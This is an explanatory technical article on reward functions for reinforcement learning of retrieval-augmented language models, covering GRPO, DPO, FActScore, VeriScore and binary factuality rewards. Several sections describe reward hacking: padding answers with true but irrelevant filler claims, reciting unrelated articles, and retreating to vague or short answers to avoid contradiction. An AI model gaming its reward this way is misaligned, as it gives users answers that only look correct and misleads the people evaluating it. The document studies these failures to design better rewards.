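# Reward functions for factuality and grounding in reinforcement learning of retrieval-augmented language models

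## How a retrieval-augmented model is trained with a reward

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using documents that a search system fetches for it. Without those documents, the model relies on its parameters, the numbers set by training. The knowledge they hold can be wrong, incomplete or out of date, and it doesn't include a company's private files or yesterday's news. Lewis and colleagues introduced the term RAG in 2020. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, a review by Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), calls RAG the default way to give a model knowledge that its parameters lack. In older systems, a designer fixes the steps in advance, typically one search and then writing the answer. In newer "agentic" systems, the model decides as it goes whether to search, what to search for, and how often.

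Even when a retrieval-augmented model retrieves good documents, it may ignore them, misread them or add information that is not in them. Reinforcement learning is one way to reduce these errors. The model writes answers, a program computes a score for each (the reward), and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The results therefore depend heavily on the reward, which is a proxy for several qualities that are easy to confuse.

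### Factuality, grounding and correctness

Suppose somebody asks when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, and the search system returns three short documents:

1. "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened on 19 March 1932."
2. "Opened in 1923, the bridge is Sydney's best-loved landmark."
3. "The main arch of the bridge spans 503 metres."

Document 2 is wrong (1923 is when construction began). Here are four answers that a model might write.

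| | Answer | Gives the reference answer, 1932 | True statements | Statements that some document supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | It opened in 1932. | Yes | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| B | It opened in 1923. | No | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| C | It opened in 1932, and its arch spans 900 metres. | Yes | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| D | It opened in 1932, and it carries trains as well as cars. | Yes | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

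Correctness means that the part of the response that answers the question matches a reference answer written in advance. Factuality means that all the statements in the response agree with the facts. No program has direct access to the facts, so in practice factuality is measured against evidence that the designers consider reliable. Grounding means that the documents the model received support the statements, whether or not those documents are right.

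Answer B is fully grounded in its source, but it is false because the source is false. Document 1 contradicts the answer, but a checker that looks only for a supporting document will pass it. *CTRL-RAG* (Tan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) calls such answers "faithfully wrong".

In real systems, the gap between supported answers and true ones can be large. DeepMind's GopherCite answers questions with word-for-word quotes from web pages. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) reports results for a version of it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to provoke common misconceptions. Human raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported by their quotes, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the system answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Menick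 and colleagues think the format encourages such answers, because the system can't support the true answer with a quote if no page states that an energy drink cannot make wings grow.

A model can also answer correctly without using the documents. For example, a model that saw the bridge's opening date many times in its original training could write answer A with or without document 1. The answer is correct either way, but it counts as grounded only when document 1 is present, even though the model reaches it the same way in both cases. Menick and colleagues concede that their own system's training encourages the answer and quote to agree but does not try to ensure that the quote is the reason for the answer.

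### Two uses of retrieval

Studies of factuality rewards use retrieval in two ways. In the first, the model reads documents while answering, as in the bridge example. In the second, the model answers from memory, and only the reward function uses retrieval, to find evidence on each statement after the answer is finished. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) make this distinction explicitly in *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation* and train a model of the first kind. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) train one of the second kind in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrain five published methods, including Chen and colleagues', and likewise give the resulting models only the question.

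Whether a model receives documents determines what a reward can measure. Without documents, the reward can measure only factuality, because the answer has nothing to be grounded in, and training can do little more than teach the model to state the facts it reliably gets right and leave out the rest. A model that receives documents must instead learn to find the right passage and keep its answer to what that passage supports. Its reward can check statements against those documents, independent evidence, or both. There is no strong reason to expect a gain in one setting to carry over to the other.

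### The training objective

In reinforcement learning the language model is the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Write $x$ for everything the model receives, $y$ for its answer, $r(x,y)$ for the reward and $\pi$ for the policy. The standard objective, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give it, is

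$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second is the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, an unchanged copy of the starting model. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy gives more probability to answers that the starting model would rarely write. The weight β controls the strength of the penalty.

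Rafailov and colleagues give two main reasons for penalizing a policy that drifts from its starting model. A reward model is accurate only for answers similar to the examples it was fitted to, so its scores become unreliable if the policy drifts too far. Without the penalty, the policy can also collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

They also write down the policy that would maximize this objective exactly:

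$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

If the rewards of two answers differ by 0.5, the optimal policy with β = 0.25 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the other by e², about 7.4. With β = 0.05, the factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000. Training may not get near this optimum. A stronger penalty (larger β) weakens the reward's effect but never reverses it, so a reward that scores the worse of two answers higher still pushes the policy toward that answer.

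When a model searches while it writes, its transcript contains text from the search engine as well as its own words. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) leaves the retrieved tokens out of the training loss, so the model is trained only on the text it wrote.

### PPO, GRPO and a group of four answers

Text is made of discrete tokens, so backpropagation cannot carry the reward through a generated answer to the model's parameters. The usual alternative is to sample answers, score them, and raise or lower the probability of each according to its advantage, meaning how much better it did than expected. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older of the two main algorithms, uses a second network, the value model, to predict the expected reward. It also clips each update to limit how much one batch of answers can change the policy, which is the model being trained. The value model is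 typically about as large as the policy, so PPO requires a lot of memory and computation.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which keeps the clipping and drops the value model. GRPO samples several answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the expectation. The advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

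If the four answers about the bridge form one group and the reward is the share of an answer's statements that some document supports, the rewards are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Their mean is 0.75, and each differs from it by 0.25, so the standard deviation is 0.25. If the reward instead depends on correctness alone, with 1 for an answer that gives 1932 and 0 otherwise, the rewards are 1, 0, 1 and 1, with the same mean and a standard deviation of about 0.43.

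| Answer | Grounding reward | Advantage | Correctness reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1932) | 1 | +1 | 1 | +0.58 |
| B (1923) | 1 | +1 | 0 | −1.73 |
| C (1932, false arch) | 0.5 | −1 | 1 | +0.58 |
| D (1932, trains) | 0.5 | −1 | 1 | +0.58 |

Training with the grounding reward makes the false answer B more likely by as much as A, and makes D less likely although every word of it is true. With the correctness reward, B becomes much less likely, but C gains as much as A even though it includes an invented arch. The algorithm works as intended in both cases. This basic form of GRPO also gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so the true and false halves of C become more or less likely together.

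If all four answers had scored alike, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the question. Dividing by the standard deviation causes the opposite problem, because a group whose rewards differ by 0.01 gets advantages as large as a group whose rewards differ by 1. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticizes this division for giving some questions more weight than others. It also finds a length bias, because GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length, which makes the penalty per token smaller for long bad answers. Chen and colleagues follow that paper's modified version of GRPO, called Dr. GRPO, and subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. The grounding advantages above would then be +0.25 and −0.25.

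### Training on fixed pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed, needs no sampling during training. Their starting point is the formula for the optimal policy. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ depends on the question and not on the answer. Compare two answers to one question and $Z(x)$ cancels. A collection of pairs, each with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, is therefore enough to train the policy directly, by minimizing

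$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the policy comes to favour the preferred answer over the rejected one more strongly than the starting model did.

The pairs can come from human judgments or from a computed score. For a DPO baseline, Chen and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question, scored them for factual accuracy and kept the pair with the largest difference in score. They also required the two answers to be nearly equal in length. More accurate answers tend to be shorter because they leave out false statements, so without this requirement the model would have learned to write very short answers.

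DPO trains on a fixed set of answer pairs, which resemble the policy's answers less and less as the policy changes. If a new kind of error appears halfway through training, it never gets a score. GRPO scores fresh answers throughout training, so it can correct new errors, but it can also reinforce any new flaw that happens to score well. The evidence on which method works better is mixed. Wang and colleagues, whose models use documents, report an average fact recall of 72.8 for their GRPO-trained model on a long-answer benchmark, against 62.8 for DPO. Amatya and colleagues, whose models answer without them, found that the choice between fresh and fixed answers mattered less than the design of the reward.

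### From human ratings to computed rewards

The early systems learned their reward from human preferences. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-only web browser and trained it to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations of answering questions with the browser. They then collected around 21,500 comparisons, in which people chose between two answers to the same question, and trained a reward model to predict the choices. Finally, they trained the imitative model to maximize this reward, using PPO with a KL penalty. People preferred the resulting model's answers to the imitative model's 58% of the time. Sampling 64 answers from the imitative model and returning the one with the highest reward was simpler and did better, winning 68% of the time. One explanation they offer is that reinforcement learning is more prone to overoptimizing the reward model, which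 means finding answers that the reward model scores too highly.

WebGPT's answers included references largely to help raters, because judging whether a source supports a claim is much easier than judging whether the claim is true. Nakano and colleagues acknowledged that this procedure encourages a model to choose references that raters will find convincing, even if they misrepresent the evidence as a whole.

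Menick and colleagues trained GopherCite to support its answers with quotes. They fitted its reward model to 33,242 rated pairs of answers. Raters judged whether each answer was plausible and whether its quote supported it. On short factual questions, with one sample per question, reinforcement learning raised the share of answers passing both tests from 50.4% to 60.9%. Choosing the best of 64 samples from the model without reinforcement learning did better, at 80.0%. On questions that call for an explanation, combining reinforcement learning with choosing among samples worked best, at 66.9%. The two evaluations used only 115 and 121 questions, so the margins of error are up to about seven points either way.

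Reward models of this kind take tens of thousands of human judgments to build, and the result is another neural network whose errors the policy can exploit. A computed reward uses a fixed procedure instead. Jin and colleagues used about the simplest one possible for Search-R1, which calls a search engine as it reasons and then puts a short final answer between markers. The reward is exact match, which *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) defines as 1 if the answer equals one of the reference answers, ignoring differences in capitalization and punctuation, and 0 otherwise. Jin and colleagues avoided a learned reward model, citing the extra computation and the sensitivity of large-scale training to the form of the reward. Across seven question-answering datasets, their method achieved an average relative improvement over RAG baselines of 41% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 20% for one with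 3 billion.

Exact match works there because the questions have answers a few words long, but it still rejects correct answers that are worded differently, such as "in March 1932" when the reference is "1932". *R1-Searcher* (2025) compared it with a reward based on F1, which gives partial credit for overlap with the reference answer, and found that F1 produced longer responses and results up to 52.6% better on average. Accepting any answer that contains the reference string does not help much, because answer C would then get full marks, as would any longer text that mentions 1932 among its errors.

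A question such as why a bridge took so long to build has no reference string to match. Two good answers may have hardly a sentence in common, and one answer may contain thirty statements, four of them false. Another language model can grade the answer as a whole, but Chen and colleagues argue that even the best models cannot reliably judge the facts in a long answer because they are prone to making things up themselves. Wang and colleagues found that such grades varied when the same response was graded several times, and that the rankings often disagreed with people's. Designers have mostly split the grading into smaller tasks, such as checking an answer's claims one at a time or testing its citations.

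### Reward hacking

Smaller parts of a reward are easier to compute, but each leaves something out. Reward hacking is raising the reward without achieving what its designers wanted. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that recites the same Wikipedia article whatever the question. The model is useless, but its answer passes a check of its claims because the article is accurate, and it earns a higher bonus for detail because the article is long.

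Their early training runs produced a milder version. When the model was asked who Leon Wildes is, its answer identified him as an immigration attorney, stated that details of his work were hard to find, and then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law. The KL penalty discourages this drift but probably cannot prevent it. Once the first sentence of a familiar article has been generated, the starting model would assign high probability to the rest, so most of the penalty falls on the opening words.

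A model that is given documents can exploit this reward without recalling any facts. Suppose a user asks when the bridge opened, and the model only copies out document 3, which contains one statement, that the arch spans 503 metres. The statement is true and the documents support it, so the answer gets full marks for both factuality and grounding, even though it doesn't give the opening date.

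## Rewarding factual accuracy

The copied sentence about the bridge's arch gets a full score because most factuality rewards only check the individual claims in an answer. Researchers built these checks to evaluate finished models and only later used them for training. The basic procedure splits an answer into claims, searches for evidence on each one, and has a verifier, usually a language model, decide whether the evidence supports it. The answer's factual precision is S/T, where S is the number of claims the evidence supports and T is the total number of claims.

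### Checking an answer claim by claim

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, developed the procedure to evaluate biographies that language models write. They considered even a sentence too coarse a unit. The average sentence in ChatGPT's biographies held 4.4 facts, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. A single verdict on the whole text is coarser still, because a biography with two thirds of its facts right and one with a tenth of them right would both get zero. FActScore breaks the text into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and gives the answer $y$ the score

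$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}\mathbb{1}[\,C \text{ supports } a\,]$$

where $A_y$ is the list of atomic facts in the answer and $C$ is a source that users trust, in this case Wikipedia. This is S/T. A model's overall score is the average of $f$ over its answers, leaving out those in which it declines to answer.

Min and colleagues first did all this by hand, at a cost of about $4 per biography. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which searches the web before answering, scored 71.5%. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure. All the models made more errors towards the end of a text. The researchers think this is partly because early errors lead to later ones. An automated version, in which a retriever and a language model did the checking, reproduced the models' overall scores with an error below 2%. This doesn't show that the automated scores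 are accurate enough for training, because errors on individual biographies can cancel out in an average, and GRPO compares single answers to the same question.

Min and colleagues state that the formula assumes there is no debate about whether the source supports a fact, every fact matters equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia nearly meet these assumptions, but an answer about why a treaty failed, checked against ten web pages, probably doesn't. Equal weighting is a particular problem in a reward because a model can make up for a wrong birthplace with a correct but trivial detail. Min and colleagues also warned that the score ignores recall, so a model can raise it by writing fewer facts.

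SAFE, a procedure from 2024, uses Google Search in place of Wikipedia. After extracting claims, it also rewrites each one to make sense on its own and drops those that aren't worth checking. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) found that SAFE still extracts almost everything, including opinions and claims such as "3.2 is a number". From a sentence that praises Longwood House as one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world, it extracts four overlapping claims, the first being that Longwood House is a place. Such overlaps distort an evaluation somewhat, but they could do more damage in a reward, because a model could learn which phrasings break up into many easy claims.

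Their own method, VeriScore, has four steps:

1. A language model goes through the answer one sentence at a time, with a few neighbouring sentences for context, and writes out the verifiable claims. Each describes one event or state, with enough detail to identify it. The model skips advice, opinion and fiction.
2. Each claim becomes a Google query. The program keeps the title, snippet and link of up to ten results.
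3. A language model marks the claim as supported if the results support every part of it and contradict none. Otherwise the claim counts as unsupported.
4. The program combines S and T into a score called F1@K, which rewards both precision and a sufficient number of supported claims.

Human raters preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons. The third step needs care because it labels a claim unsupported both when the search results contradict it and when they are inconclusive. When Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results, the results supported 55% of the claims and contradicted only 2.8%. The other 42% were inconclusive, typically because no result mentioned some part of the claim. So about fifteen in sixteen of the claims that VeriScore would call unsupported were inconclusive. A policy trained on this label learns to avoid statements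 that are hard to look up as well as false ones.

### Making the check fast enough for training

VeriScore's original program takes about two minutes per answer, which is tolerable for a one-time evaluation. But in reinforcement learning, every sampled answer needs a score before the model can update. Chen and colleagues trained on about 3,900 questions with four answers to each, or nearly 16,000 answers. Checking them one at a time with the original program would take about 22 days.

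Their faster version runs the same steps but does as much as possible in parallel. It sends all the sentences of an answer to the claim extractor in one batch, starts the web searches without waiting for earlier ones to return, and verifies all the claims in another batch. The average time fell to under five seconds per answer. The speed also came from hardware. Eight copies of Llama-3.3-70B, a large open model, did the extraction and verification on 32 high-end GPUs, while training the policy used 40. *VeriFastScore* (2025) describes another effort to speed up VeriScore.

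For the final evaluation, Chen and colleagues went back to the original VeriScore, which uses different models from the training version to extract and verify claims. This partly protects against mistaking a policy that has learned one verifier's peculiarities for a more accurate one, but both versions follow the same procedure and share its weaknesses.

### Turning the counts into a reward

The designer still has to choose a formula for computing the reward from S and T. Suppose one answer contains 10 claims, all true, and another contains 40, of which 36 are true. If the verifier makes no mistakes, the scores are as follows.

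| Score | 10 claims, all true | 40 claims, 36 true |
|---|---|---|
| S/T | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| S/(T+1) | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| All-or-nothing | 1 | 0 |
| F1@K, with K = 20 | 0.67 | 0.95 |

S/T is higher for the shorter answer. It would also be 1.00 for an answer with a single true claim, so a policy can raise S/T by omitting all low-confidence claims.

Chen and colleagues use S/(T+1) for the accuracy part of their reward, where S is the number of true claims in an answer and T is the total number of claims. They added the one to avoid dividing by zero when an answer contains no claims, but it also slightly rewards detail. An answer with a single true claim scores 0.5. Going from one true claim to ten adds 0.41 to the score, while going from ten to forty adds only another 0.07.

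The all-or-nothing score gives the longer answer zero even though 36 of its 40 claims are true, the same score it would get if all 40 were false. Min and colleagues designed FActScore to replace this kind of scoring.

F1@K reverses the ranking of the two answers. It is the harmonic mean of precision, S/T, and a rough measure of recall, min(S/K, 1), where K is the number of supported claims needed for full recall. Song and colleagues set K for each type of question to the median number of claims in the answers of the models they tested. The ranking depends on K. With K = 10, the shorter answer would score higher, 1.00 to 0.95. Chen and colleagues object that K is a poor guide to how many claims a good answer to a given question should contain, and they report S itself.

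The formulas also differ in how they treat length when accuracy stays the same. Suppose that a model gets each claim right 95% of the time, independently of the others. Its average reward is then:

| Claims in the answer | S/T | S/(T+1) | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| 40 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.13 |

Length does not change the average S/T score, and the model can raise it only by choosing safer claims. S/(T+1) favours longer answers. The all-or-nothing score heavily penalises length, because an answer with 20 claims has 20 chances to fail. Real claims are not independent. Their errors tend to cluster, which makes a perfect long answer somewhat more likely than the table suggests, but later claims in an answer are also less accurate, which has the opposite effect.

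Another weakness of any score based on the share of supported claims is that true statements can dilute false ones. An answer with six true claims and four false ones has a precision of 0.60. Adding 20 true but useless statements raises precision to 0.87, even though all four errors remain. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), the report on a medical model, describes this way of gaming a penalty based on the share of hallucinated claims. Amatya and colleagues use the term "filler claims" for true, supported claims that don't address the question. When they retrained Chen and colleagues' method, they found that the reward for a biography rose with the number of filler claims, even though the full reward includes a relevance term.

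### The binary retrieval-augmented reward

Under an all-or-nothing score, adding filler to an answer cannot make up for an error. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* bases its training method on this property. Its binary retrieval-augmented reward is 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and retrieved text, and 0 otherwise. The policy answers from memory, and only the reward uses retrieval. The paper first appeared in October 2025, and the later conference version keeps the method and adds a theoretical result.

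The procedure is simpler than VeriScore's because it involves no claim extraction and no search during training. Before training, the researchers ran a Google search for each question and stored up to ten web pages, dropping questions with fewer than three reliable ones. To score an answer, the program picks eight passages from the stored pages by keyword matching. The verifier, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, reads the passages and the whole answer together and returns 0 or 1. Chen and colleagues doubt that a language model can judge the facts in a long answer, but they object mainly to models that judge from memory, and this verifier is given evidence. It could still overlook one wrong date among forty claims.

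An answer can more easily avoid contradicting the documents than be supported by them. Suppose the Sydney Harbour Bridge question comes with only the two accurate documents, one giving the opening date and the other the length of the arch. The answer that gives the arch as 900 metres contradicts a document and gets 0. The answer that adds that the bridge carries trains gets 1, although neither document mentions trains. That reward is deserved because the bridge does carry trains, but an invented detail would also get 1 if no passage addressed it. Passages chosen for the question are also unlikely to contradict a statement about something else.

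If the inaccurate document, which says that the bridge opened in 1923, is put back, a verifier that follows its instructions literally also has to fail the correct answer, because 1932 contradicts that document. VeriScore would do no better. One source supports the date and another contradicts it, so VeriScore would treat the claim as inconclusive and count it as unsupported.

The October 2025 version reports results for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The hallucination rate is the percentage of claims that a FActScore-style check finds unsupported, averaged over biographies and questions about other real-world entities, many of them obscure. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use a judge model to compare answers to general requests, with corrections for length or style.

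| Qwen3-8B | Long-form hallucination rate | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9 | 54.7 | 18.7 |
| DPO on VeriScore pairs | 53.4 | 53.0 | 18.3 |
| Judge model's score as reward | 65.4 | 55.0 | 18.0 |
| VeriScore as reward | 40.6 | 42.2 | 14.9 |
| Binary reward | 37.5 | 53.9 | 17.9 |

Using the judge model's score as the reward made hallucination worse. In one example, correcting a factual error in an answer raised the score by only 0.1, apparently because the judge gave more weight to thorough elaboration. The binary reward and the VeriScore reward both removed many unsupported claims. The gap between them is modest, and it nearly disappears on the questions about other entities, where the hallucination rates were 29.2 and 29.5. They differed more in general answer quality, where the VeriScore reward lowered the AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points and the binary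 reward lowered it by 0.8. For the 4-billion-parameter model, however, the binary reward's hallucination rate was about nine points lower (37.7 against 46.9), and the VeriScore reward lowered the AlpacaEval score by only 3.3 points.

Under the binary reward, the average number of claims in the 8-billion-parameter model's biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The model therefore made about 16 fewer unsupported claims per biography. This is about the best result one could hope for from a model that answers from memory, although the counts don't measure whether the remaining facts are as specific as before.

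The VeriScore baseline seems to have rewarded the share of supported claims, with no relevance term. The paper describes a variant that counts uncontradicted claims "instead of supported claims", mentions no other component, and reports that the trained model drifted towards irrelevant facts and trivially true generalities. Chen and colleagues saw a similar loss of quality when they trained on precision alone, and adding a relevance term reversed it. The 42.2 on AlpacaEval is therefore good evidence against using raw VeriScore as a reward, but much weaker evidence against a claim-based reward with a relevance term. The researchers also stopped training the baseline after 1,000 steps, half the usual number, because its results on other benchmarks would otherwise have deteriorated.

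### How well a binary reward resists hacking

A model can apparently increase its reward by giving shorter or vaguer answers, although a lay summary of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* states that models "can't cheat by giving vaguer or shorter answers". By the arithmetic above, a model that is right 95% of the time per claim can roughly double its reward by making five claims instead of twenty. Vagueness also helps, since "the bridge opened in the twentieth century" is harder to contradict than "the bridge opened on 19 March 1932". An answer with no factual content cannot contradict anything, and an explicit "I don't know" receives the full reward.

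The paper shows theoretically that the method makes answers with errors less likely while preserving the distribution of error-free answers. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales the results. All error-free answers have $r=1$ and get the same factor, so one that was twice as likely as another before training remains twice as likely afterwards. A reward such as S/(T+1) doesn't preserve this distribution, because it also pushes the policy from one error-free answer towards another.

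This result limits the shift towards short answers but doesn't rule it out. Suppose the starting model writes five-claim and twenty-claim answers equally often, again with 95% accuracy per claim. Among its error-free answers, 68% are short, because more of the long ones contain a mistake. An optimal policy that no longer makes errors would therefore write short answers 68% of the time instead of 50%, and reducing β further would not increase that share.

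In actual training with the KL penalty's weight β set to 0.001, the model learned to write brief, uninformative answers, which lowered both its hallucination rate and its AlpacaEval score. With β at 0.003, the answers stayed informative. In theory the two settings should produce nearly the same policy, since $e^{1/\beta}$ is extremely large in both cases. The difference probably arises during training. Once a policy has found a short, safe kind of answer, it earns a reward of 1 almost every time, and little is left to move it back towards the starting model's fuller answers. If its KL divergence from that model were 50, the penalty would be 0.05 at the weaker setting and 0.15 at the stronger one. Resistance to hacking therefore depends on both the reward and a well-chosen penalty, and here a threefold change in the penalty's weight was enough to lose it.

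The researchers also tried three intermediate designs, and each one failed in its own way:

- Giving 1 whenever VeriScore exceeds 0.5 still left the reward sensitive to the style of an answer, and the quality of the answers fell. So making the reward binary is not enough by itself. Filler can still lift an answer over the threshold. For example, three extra true claims raise a precision of 4/10 to 7/13.
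- Scoring the share of claims that the evidence doesn't contradict avoids punishing claims that the search failed to settle. The model responded with statements that were true but less relevant.
- Having the same kind of verifier rate an answer's factuality from 0 to 10 removes the need to extract claims. The model learned to write in the styles that the verifier tended to rate highly.

The strict version does better because no amount of true material or pleasing style is supposed to make up for an error. It also gives a policy no extra reward for adding filler to an answer that already passes.

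Such a strict reward can leave GRPO with no training signal, because if every answer in a group contains an error, they all score 0. The researchers sampled eight answers per question. A weaker model that gets 80% of its claims right would write a flawless twenty-claim answer about 1% of the time, so it would learn nothing from roughly nine groups in ten. *SEVA* (2026), a paper on training a model to verify attributions, proves a result of this kind and argues that it applies to any task in which an output must get several components right at once. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, calls the problem its most repeated failure and recommends continuous rewards wherever possible. Even when some answers in a group pass, the reward doesn't distinguish between degrees of error, so an answer with one wrong date gets the same 0 as a complete fabrication.

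Fewer than a third of the claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies were correct before training, which should have made it a hard case. If the reward had required support for every claim, almost no biography of thirty claims could have earned it. Training probably worked because the reward requires only the absence of contradictions, which is a more lenient test, and because the model could write fewer claims. Both features may have made it possible for the model to learn from the reward, though they seem like weaknesses in a measure of factuality.

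### A second comparison

In May 2026 a different team compared the two rewards on five models, using them as baselines for its own method (Luo, Peng and colleagues, *Only Say What You Know*, 2026). That method teaches a model to label its reasoning steps as reliable or unreliable and to build the answer from the reliable ones. The team's VeriScore reward included terms for detail and relevance, following Chen and colleagues, so it was a stronger baseline to compare with the binary reward than raw precision. The team scored all the answers with VeriScore's F1@K, using GPT-5 to extract and verify claims, and averaged the scores over five benchmarks.

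| Model | F1@K before | VeriScore reward | Binary reward | Precision before | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 55.1 | 55.5 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 60.2 | 60.3 | 62.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 62.7 | 64.9 | 63.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.8 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 56.4 | 54.4 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 62.9 | 63.0 | 62.6 |

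The two rewards produce F1@K scores within 0.7 points of each other. Neither improves the Qwen models much. The Llama models improve because they make more supported claims, while their precision stays about the same or falls. With the binary reward, the recall part of Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 67.7 to 81.0, although one would expect a reward that favours short answers to lower it. The Llama models also had an extra training stage that taught them to reason before answering, which may account for some of the gain.

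These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. Both teams trained Qwen3-8B with a binary reward and tested it on the same set of biographies. Precision rose from about 24% to 54% in the October 2025 results but fell from 30.7% to 29.6% in Luo and colleagues' results. The teams' precision checks differ in some details, but the starting values are close enough that this is unlikely to explain a gap of about thirty points. A difference in training is a more likely cause. Luo and colleagues may have used a stronger KL penalty, different questions or fewer steps, any of which could leave the model almost unchanged. Researchers also have less reason to tune a baseline than their own method, which applies to the VeriScore baseline in the first comparison and to both baselines in the second.

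The near-tie fits the idea that the binary reward's main advantage was over a claim-based reward without a relevance term, but it doesn't confirm it. Both rewards had too little effect on the Qwen models for a useful comparison, and F1@K gives filler the same credit as useful claims. Settling the question would require training models with each reward until their behavior clearly changes, then comparing the relevance of their answers as well as the accuracy.

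Both comparisons concern models that answer from memory. Giving such models documents can make a far larger difference than training with either reward does. When Luo and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B retrieved documents without further training, its F1@K on the biographies rose from 39.9 to 84.4. Training it with either reward, without documents, left the score at 40.0. The benefit of documents varies widely with the questions. On FAVA, a set of information-seeking queries, they raised the same model's score only from 71.2 to 73.2.

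## Rewarding coverage with lists of required points

Even with good documents, a model can write an accurate answer that leaves out most of the substance. Suppose somebody asks why a bridge took so long to build, and the retrieved pages give six reasons. An answer that correctly states only one of them has a factual precision of 1, the same as an answer that correctly states all six.

F1@K rewards answers with more supported claims, but it counts a filler claim as much as a reason. To reward coverage properly, a designer needs a list of the points that a good answer to each question contains. Coverage is then the share of those points that the answer states. Most training questions come without such a list, and having experts write thousands of lists would be too slow and expensive.

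### Building a checklist from the retrieved pages

Wang and colleagues build the list from the same web pages that the model reads. Their method, RioRAG, trains on 10,000 questions from ELI5, a collection of questions that call for long explanations. They throw away the human-written answers and keep only the questions. For each question, the reward works as follows:

1. A language model reads each retrieved page separately and writes down the points most relevant to the question, one short sentence per point, using only what is on the page.
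2. A language model merges the points from all the pages into one checklist. It drops irrelevant points and exact duplicates, but keeps two points that differ slightly in focus.
3. The program computes the score $s$, the share of checklist items that the answer contains.
4. If the answer is too long, the program reduces the score.

Handling one page at a time keeps the inputs short, which helps because judge models tend to miss evidence in long texts. When the checklist work overlaps with training, it takes 0.72 seconds per training sample, compared with 1.19 seconds for a judge model that grades the answer directly.

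The final reward for an answer of length $l$ is

$$r=\begin{cases}s\,\exp\!\left[-k\left(\dfrac{l-l_0}{\tau}\right)^{m}\right] & l>l_0\\[2mm] s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $l_0$ is the length an answer can reach without penalty, τ sets how quickly the penalty grows beyond that, and $k$ and $m$ control the shape of the curve. Only the final answer counts towards $l$, so the model can reason at length beforehand. Wang and colleagues do not state the values they used. An illustrative example could use $l_0$ = 300 words, τ = 300 words, $k$ = 1 and $m$ = 2, with a checklist of ten points.

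| Length | Points covered | Score before the penalty | Penalty factor | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 words | 6 of 10 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 450 words | 8 of 10 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 600 words | 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

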